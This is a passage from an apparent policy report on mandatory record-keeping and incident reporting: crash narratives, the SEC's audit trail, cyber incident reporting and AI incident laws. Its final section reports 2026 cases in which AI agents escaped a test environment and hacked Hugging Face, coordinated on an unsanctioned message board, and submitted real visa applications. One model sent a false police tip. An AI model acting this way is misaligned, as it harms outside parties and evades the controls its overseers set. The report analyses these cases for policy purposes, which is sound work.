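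In February 2022 a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction, which kept the text secret while the case continued. The ruling did not settle the law for other companies. The secrecy hurt the public, because passengers and other road users have an interest in knowing how a driverless car behaves when something goes wrong.

Still, Waymo's claim was stronger than Tesla's in one respect. A document on how a company tests for and responds to failures comes from its engineering work, and a competitor might copy it, whereas a crash narrative mostly describes an event on a public street. Some narratives will contain engineering details, such as which sensor failed, but NHTSA's bracket system lets a company hide those words and leave the rest visible. The system would work well if the chief counsel refused claims that covered the whole narrative.

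### Letting researchers in without publishing

European law takes another approach for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires them to give approved researchers, but not the public, access to internal data needed to study certain risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, or to assess what the platforms do about those risks.

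Researchers apply to a national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request if it approves them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also request only the data the project needs and publish their results for free. Applications opened on October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

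A platform can object within 15 days if access would endanger its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the purpose. Under the Act's preamble, commercial interests should not lead to refusal of data that the research needs. A regulator can require researchers to work inside a secure computer system, where they can analyse records without taking copies away. Under the American exemption, by contrast, an agency usually has to choose between releasing a passage to everyone and withholding it from everyone outside the government.

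A similar scheme for crash reports could let a university team read every Tesla narrative, count how often the system failed to detect a stationary vehicle, and publish the count without the text. It would need a new legal basis, since NHTSA says it cannot share information claimed as confidential even with the states. It would do little for a *Post* reporter or the family of someone who died, who want to know about one particular crash and would not normally qualify as researchers.

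The European scheme is too new to show how often platforms will invoke trade secrets or how quickly regulators will overrule those claims. Platforms have already resisted a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers access to data that anyone can see on the site. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

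## Stock trading records and cyber incident reports

The disputes over crash reports were about what the public could read. Brokers, and later the operators of power plants, banks and hospitals, objected to the government gathering sensitive records from a whole industry in one place. Neither mandate has been abolished, but critics of the securities database got customers' names removed from it, and the duty to report cyberattacks was still not in force more than four years after Congress ordered it.

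### The flash crash and the 2012 rule

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. During this "flash crash", more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the same securities' prices moments before. The SEC and the futures regulator took nearly five months to publish a full explanation.

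The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail less than three weeks after the crash, so it had almost certainly begun work on the proposal earlier. The existing records were already inadequate. Stocks and options had separate audit trails, and the SEC notes that combining them was slow and prone to error. The electronic blue sheets covered only completed trades, so regulators could not use them to detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand.

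The audit trail would have helped show how the crash spread through the stock market, but not how it began. The regulators traced the crash to a fund's automated programme for selling 75,000 stock index futures contracts, and the audit trail does not cover futures.

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the system together. The SEC first wanted real-time reports but settled for reports by the next morning. The exchanges missed their first deadline in November 2017, then replaced their contractor with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019.

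### How the system follows an order

When an investor asks a broker to buy 500 shares, the broker may pass the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange. The broker, the second firm and the exchange each report what they did with the order, including any change or cancellation. For most handovers, both the sender and the receiver file a report. Identifiers in the reports let the central system link the steps into a chain and give the chain a single number.

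Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. They learn of errors by noon and have until 8 a.m. on the third day to correct them. Regulators get the finished chain by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. This is too slow to stop a crash in progress but fast enough for an investigation.

Regulators also need to know when orders at several brokers come from the same person, because a manipulator can spread trades across accounts. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 would have done this by collecting social security numbers. Since 2020 the system has used a code instead, which it creates in two steps:

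1. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into an interim value and sends only that value to an isolated database.
2. The database converts the interim value again, into a permanent customer code.

The same number always produces the same code, so regulators can follow one customer across brokers without knowing the customer's identity. Brokers never see the code. If regulators want a name, they look up the accounts linked to the code and ask the brokers that hold them.

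The method works less well for foreigners, who may show a passport to one broker and a different document to another. They can end up with several codes, which hides part of their trading.

### Breach risk and the removal of names

Opponents argued that one successful break-in would expose every American investor. The SEC gave them an example in 2017, when it disclosed that intruders had entered its system for company filings and might have traded on what they found. In July 2026 the American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, repeated the argument after a leak of SEC case files. The association took an inspector general's inquiry into the leak as proof of a continuing risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

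In January 2025, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the security of the Consolidated Audit Trail but said it should stop collecting personal information on retail investors. He seems to have concluded that even a well-protected database can be a bad idea if a single failure would do enough damage. Less than a month later, the SEC suspended much of the requirement to report that information.

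| Date of SEC order | What the exchanges no longer had to collect |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers of individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, and the names and addresses of companies and authorised traders |

The 2026 order also made the earlier exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. A thief could still learn a good deal from the trading orders alone, because a large fund may trade in a pattern that a rival would recognise without seeing its name.

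Other opponents made a constitutional argument. The American Securities Association told the SEC that collecting personal information had violated the Fourth Amendment, and a class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, disputes the agency's authority to require the system. The 2016 trucking judgment gives the SEC only limited help, because it concerned people who had chosen to work in a closely regulated industry, unlike someone who buys a few shares. The SEC has a better precedent in *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in records their bank keeps. But in 2018 the Court declined to extend that reasoning to phone location data, so it is not certain that *Miller* would cover trading records. In February 2026 the Texas judge kept the case on hold until July. Now that the system is dropping customers' names,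 the strongest part of the complaint mostly concerns past collection.

Collecting less data also had drawbacks, some of which affect brokers. In 2016 the SEC expected them to report to both the new system and the blue sheets for at most two and a half years, but the blue sheets still exist, partly because they hold customer details that the audit trail no longer has. The blue sheets lack the account identifiers that would link those details to the audit trail, and firms have 10 business days to answer a request.

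When the exchanges raised the possibility of also abolishing the customer codes, industry objected. Brokers' representatives feared a flood of requests from regulators who could no longer trace customers themselves, and the New York Stock Exchange said it needed the codes for its own policing. The Financial Information Forum, whose participants include brokers and exchanges, instead proposed a system that would let regulators send an account identifier to a broker and receive the customer's details. SIFMA suggested something similar.

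Leaving customers' names with the firms that already have them seems the best of the available designs. Regulators can detect a suspicious pattern in the pooled record, but they have to ask about a particular account to learn whose it is. This is slower than a single search, and the SEC had still not built the system by April 2026.

### Who pays for the database

Running costs reached several times the SEC's original estimate, mainly because the volume of data grew. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of what the system took in during 2024. Options quotes accounted for much of the growth, rising from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

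The exchanges then cut their budget by $92 million in little more than a year, which suggests that nobody had pushed hard enough to control costs before. Some of the savings came from keeping data for less time. The SEC now lets the exchanges delete data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. It has also approved a spending cap.

Brokers had reason to complain about how the system was run, because they had no vote on the committee that set the budget. Each exchange had one vote, so four corporate groups that own several exchanges together held 21 of the 27 votes. The SEC could not give brokers a vote, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2022 that only the exchanges and FINRA may vote on such committees.

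In September 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third of the database's cost to the exchanges, a third to the buyer's broker and a third to the seller's, but let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. On July 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the formula. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges shift the whole cost to brokers, and that it had relied on an economic analysis from 2016 although costs had since risen greatly. The ruling concerned the funding and left the database running.

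The exchanges kept the audit trail running with reserves they had collected under the formula that the court had rejected. In January 2026 Citadel petitioned the SEC to restrict how the exchanges build up and use such reserves. The SEC replied in February that the petition raised important questions, which it would consider in its wider review of the audit trail, but that it would not start a rulemaking immediately. In March it rejected the argument that the judgment or the plan had barred the exchanges from using the money.

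The SEC approved a replacement formula in March 2026. It keeps the three equal shares but bars the exchanges from charging a fee that directly passes on their share. They may still recover the money indirectly through their general charges, so the change may matter less than it appears to. Brokers' fees under the formula must end by March 31, 2028. According to the Federal Register (2026), the rate for the rest of 2026 was $0.000001 a share, or a tenth of a cent for a trade of 1,000 shares, with the first invoices due in June. The American Securities Association has challenged the new formula in the Eleventh Circuit as well.

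### The plan for the SEC to take over

The SEC's November 2026 proposal to take over the system would also rescind Rule 613. SIFMA, the brokers' association, supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). FINRA, Citadel and the exchange groups Nasdaq and Cboe had also asked for public funding, according to Legis1.

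Public funding would not necessarily spare investors the expense. By law the SEC recovers its annual appropriation through fees on the exchanges, which charge their members, who charge their customers. The main benefit would be that Congress could question the budget each year, which would give the SEC an incentive to keep the system small.

The proposal would put the whole database directly in the government's hands, which is in tension with the original complaint about government surveillance. Public records requests could also become a bigger issue, although the exemption for confidential business information should protect most of the data. Presumably the industry accepts this because the names are being removed. There is also some doubt about whether the agency can run the database. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reports that SEC chair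 Paul Atkins planned to examine whether it had the resources.

The proposal would also require brokers to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, because the system can't put orders in sequence if firms' clocks don't match.

### What Congress offered companies that report cyberattacks

A company that reports a cyberattack reveals its own weaknesses and perhaps evidence of negligence. Congress tried to address this in the cyber reporting act of 2022 by pairing the duty to report with legal protections.

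The company must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to require a report. It must also update its report when it learns something substantially new.

In return, the Act exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and from state public records laws. This protection is much stronger than what car makers have for crash narratives, because nobody has to prove that a particular report is confidential or that releasing it would cause harm.

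Filing a report with CISA does not waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret. After an attack, companies often hire investigators through their lawyers in the hope that the findings will be privileged. If filing could waive privilege, a lawyer might well advise telling CISA as little as possible.

The Act also limits how the reports can be used in lawsuits. Nobody can sue a company for having submitted one, and neither the report nor drafts made solely to prepare it can be used as evidence. Server logs, emails and other records that would have existed anyway remain available to the other side. A customer whose data was stolen can still sue, but must prove the case without the company's report.

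Similarly, federal, state and local agencies may not penalise a company using information obtained solely through its report to CISA. They can still act on information from other sources, and law enforcement can use the reports to pursue the attackers.

If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an attack, it first asks the company for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can go to court, where a judge can hold the company in contempt. CISA can also pass subpoenaed material to prosecutors and regulators. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, this material would get none of the protections that reports have. A company that hides an attack therefore risks worse treatment than one that reports it, although the Act sets no fine for late reporting. The subpoena power does not apply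 to state and local governments.

The bargain resembles the one pilots got from the FAA, but without a trusted third party like NASA to remove the names. CISA keeps the company's identity and can share the report with other federal agencies, so companies have to trust the legal limits. They also have to trust CISA's security, because records of companies' weaknesses can attract intruders. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data.

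### Scope and burden

Congress let CISA decide which companies the duty would cover. In April 2024 the agency proposed to include every organisation in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that was too large to count as a small business, along with some smaller ones, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people. The sectors are broad, and the commercial facilities sector, for example, includes hotels and stadiums.

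| CISA's estimates for the 2024 proposal | |
|---|---|
| Organisations covered | 316,244 |
| Reports over the 11-year period of analysis | 210,525 |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
| Cost to the federal government | $1.2 billion |

Trade associations replied that the agency had gone well beyond infrastructure whose failure would endanger the country. They also thought the definition of a substantial incident would catch too many events, and that the long list of questions would distract the people trying to stop the attack.

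The average cost is modest, at roughly $4,400 per organisation over the whole period, and most would file one report or none. The objection about timing is stronger than the one about money, because the average doesn't reflect the strain on a security team during the three days it has to report a serious attack. The breadth of the rule is harder to judge. CISA wants many reports because an attack on a small utility may be the first sign of a campaign against larger ones, but the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the reports help only if someone has time to read them.

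After missing its October 2025 deadline, CISA aimed for May 2026 and then for September. SC Media attributes the delays partly to a shutdown of its parent department, so industry pressure was not the only cause. CISA also held public meetings in 2026 to hear the objections again. When the final text went to the White House in October, the law firm Wiley told companies in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that they had one more chance to be heard.

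CISA has not yet said publicly how far it has narrowed the rule. Mascellino reports that in November the agency expanded its existing incident form with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The answers should help CISA recognise the same attacker in several places, but a company may not know them after three days.

### One attack, several reports

Many of the companies that CISA wants to hear from already report to someone else. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, which 22 agencies administered. A single attack on a utility can trigger several of them, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains. Some of the main ones are:

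| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operators, once the rule is in force | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred |
| Banks | Their federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | Investors, through a public filing with the SEC | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
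| Hospitals and health insurers | The health department and the patients | 60 days after discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people |

The government is close to imposing a separate 72-hour reporting duty on federal contractors, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*.

Congress tried to limit duplicate reporting. A company need not report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, but this exception applies only once the two agencies have signed an agreement to share the information. The Act separately requires federal agencies to forward the incident reports they receive to CISA within 24 hours, so companies could reasonably ask why they should file twice.

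In September 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The agreements will be a better test of that fit than the text of the rule.

Merging the duties also has a drawback for companies. The ban on using reports for enforcement does not apply to a regulator that expressly accepts a report to CISA as compliance with its own rule. Filing once would save a company time, but its regulator could then use the report against it, so some companies may prefer to keep filing twice. The SEC's requirement is even harder to merge with CISA's, because it exists to inform investors and CISA's reports are confidential. A listed company could report an attack to CISA in confidence on Monday and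 have to announce it publicly by the end of the week.

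## Laws that make AI developers keep logs and report incidents

Cyber reporting rules require the organisation that suffers an attack to report it, and their drafters did not plan for an attack that nobody ordered. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its agents, programs that use a model to act without step-by-step instructions, escaped the test environment and reached the open internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in and notified the European Union's regulator. Officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

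As of December 2026, the EU and California require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law. The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duty to keep logs, but legislators have agreed to postpone it until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act of 2024 requires logging in "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what people use them for. It includes software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, scores people for credit or helps the police assess evidence. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after they go on sale and oversee their daily operation.

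Article 12 mostly lets the developer decide what to log. The exception is a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Its log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 divide responsibility for storing logs between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If an employer uses a hiring tool that runs on the developer's servers, the developer will hold most of the logs. National authorities can demand logs if they give reasons, but providers and deployers don't have to submit them routinely.

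American trucking companies must also keep driving logs for six months. Six months seems adequate for a roadside inspection but short for a rejected job applicant, who may not suspect the software until much later.

The duty also does not cover most of the deployment data that AI companies hold, since having millions of users does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

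### When Europe requires a report

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
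- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the inquiry. This duty depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will have little effect before the postponed dates.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. The office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

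The Act doesn't turn "undue delay" into a number of days. A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does so for companies that choose to sign it:

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
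| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Companies that sign the code also promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to keep the relevant records for five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

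### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable in Europe?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused none of the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not have to be reported.

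The dispute matters less for OpenAI because the code it signed lists serious cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had not signed could argue that the Act never mentions them. It could also question whether the Act covers the incident, since the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market and OpenAI was testing these models internally.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent the two companies requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had issued its first formal requests to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.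 Its capacity is modest, with a staff of 36 in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Developers therefore make the first decision about whether an incident is serious enough, and they have an obvious interest in deciding that it is not.

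European law also requires neither an independent investigation of incidents nor regular sharing of findings with other developers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

### Three state laws with one threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and became the template for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 defines frontier models, which are among the most powerful available, as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

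| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Threshold | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
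| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

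California exempts these reports from its Public Records Act, much as Congress shielded cyber incident reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. An event must fall into one of four groups:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
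- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

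The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, which rules out the first and third groups, and the damage was far smaller than the second requires. Only the fourth could plausibly have applied. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. That looks like getting around controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But for an incident to fall in the fourth group, the law also requires that the model deceived its developer and that there is evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

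State officials decided that the break-in did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition in any of the three laws. California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, but the suit concerns the attack, not a failure to report it.

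An earlier California bill, SB 1047, might have produced a different answer. Senator Scott Wiener proposed it before he wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted by itself in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties. The New York legislature passed similar wording in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to SB 53. Under either text, regulators could have argued that agents that could and would break into another company showed such a risk. The developer could have disputed this, but neither text required that someone had already been hurt.

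### What developers objected to, and what they won

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI's risks because they affected national security. Eight California members of Congress also opposed the bill, as Pho recounts.

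Developers and trade associations still complained about conflicting state rules when Wiener returned with SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature partly granted this request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as SB 53's, which developers can then follow instead.

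The complaint that these laws conflict is fairly weak for incident reports. The three states use nearly the same definition of an incident, so a company that reports everything within 72 hours, and within a day when lives are in danger, should meet all three deadlines. The European threshold differs more because it includes breaches of fundamental rights that no American state law mentions. The burden on companies would grow if states rewrote the definition separately, and several people are now asking California to rewrite its version.

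Legislators made other concessions on burden and secrecy:

- The version of SB 53 that Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July 2025 included independent audits from 2030. The final law does not.
- California lets developers black out trade secrets, and details that could endanger security, in the safety documents they must publish.
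- New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor's amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

Not all developers opposed SB 53; Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Critics thought the state had given away too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the protection for employees who raise concerns. The final text mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a breakout might not qualify, even though regulators might have no other source if the developer decided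 not to report it.

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence before legislators adopt stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes this case on behalf of a group of researchers, several of whom have since joined AI companies or the California office that receives the reports. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence. The paper itself concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the reporting threshold excludes every breakout of 2026, the state will learn about them only when the public does.

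### OpenAI asks for a wider duty

After the break-in, OpenAI changed its position. In August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

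That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, but several other episodes from 2026 would fall outside it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident seems to have compromised confidential information, but in both cases a model being tested took actions in the real world, and its developer didn't notice in time.

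The Philadelphia case shows another weakness in reporting deadlines. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. California's deadline runs from discovery, so the law would have allowed most of that delay even if its reporting threshold had been low enough to include the tip. A short deadline therefore helps only if developers also have to look for incidents.

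In September, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The regulations may widen the duty, but as of December the threshold in SB 53 is unchanged.

Some critics think the laws cover too few companies as well as too few events. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading worm. A law aimed at the largest developers would not require a report from someone who downloaded such a model and lost control of it.

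### What Washington asks developers to do

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws sometimes apply, such as the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents and state laws on leaks of personal data. But according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no breach or consumer harm.

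Voluntary disclosure has been inconsistent. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and let METR investigate. In September it released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But when one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

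On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

The White House became more insistent after the visa applications came to light. In October its new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they discussed no new laws or rules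 at their first formal meeting, on October 15. They instead asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system. The task force cited no statute that would let it punish a late report, so its demand is closer to political pressure than to a recorder mandate or a reporting law.

### The October 2026 key practices

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the advice is particularly relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, where several of the 2026 breakouts began.

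The agencies' definition of an incident is far wider than California's. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The incident doesn't have to harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company. Examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment. The agencies exclude cases where an attacker tricked the agent into acting, because the agent was following somebody's instructions.

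The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance advises developers to set criteria and severity scores for both, and to give affected outsiders a way to report problems. The agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies could rate the same event quite differently.

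The guidance advises developers to preserve the relevant records, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agents did. They should then analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. The guidance also sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Hoefer, who summarises these provisions, thinks near misses may reveal which failures repeatedly come close to happening.

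This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications, and apparently the false police tip too. The guidance fits the events of 2026 best, but developers are not required to follow it, and it sets no legally binding retention period. GovAI recommends that legislators specify what data developers must preserve, since an investigator can do little if the logs no longer exist.

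### Legal exposure and the bills in Congress

Hoefer points out that AI developers, like other companies, risk having a candid report used against them in court. The 2022 cyber reporting act limits this use of reports on cyberattacks, but it has no special provision for a developer whose agents attacked someone else.

The administration may be trying to offer something similar without a statute. In mid-November the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company and its account relies on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain. Such advice would not bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and agencies could reverse it.

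On December 3 the Justice Department told companies that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct that involves it. Its memo refers to the September accord in describing the controls companies should use to detect and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The accord may therefore carry some weight with prosecutors despite being voluntary.

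Several proposals would place binding duties on AI companies. Merken and Scarcella describe one bill that would require them to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another Senate proposal would impose a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. The government would then have information about safeguards but might not get a report each time one failed.

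Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

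The revision matters for incident reports because federal law could add to the state duties or replace them. If Congress replaced them with a weaker rule, New York and Illinois could lose their 72-hour deadlines soon after they took effect. A federal duty that used the agencies' definition of a control incident would cover events that none of the three states' laws now cover.

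## Designing a duty to log and share AI deployment data

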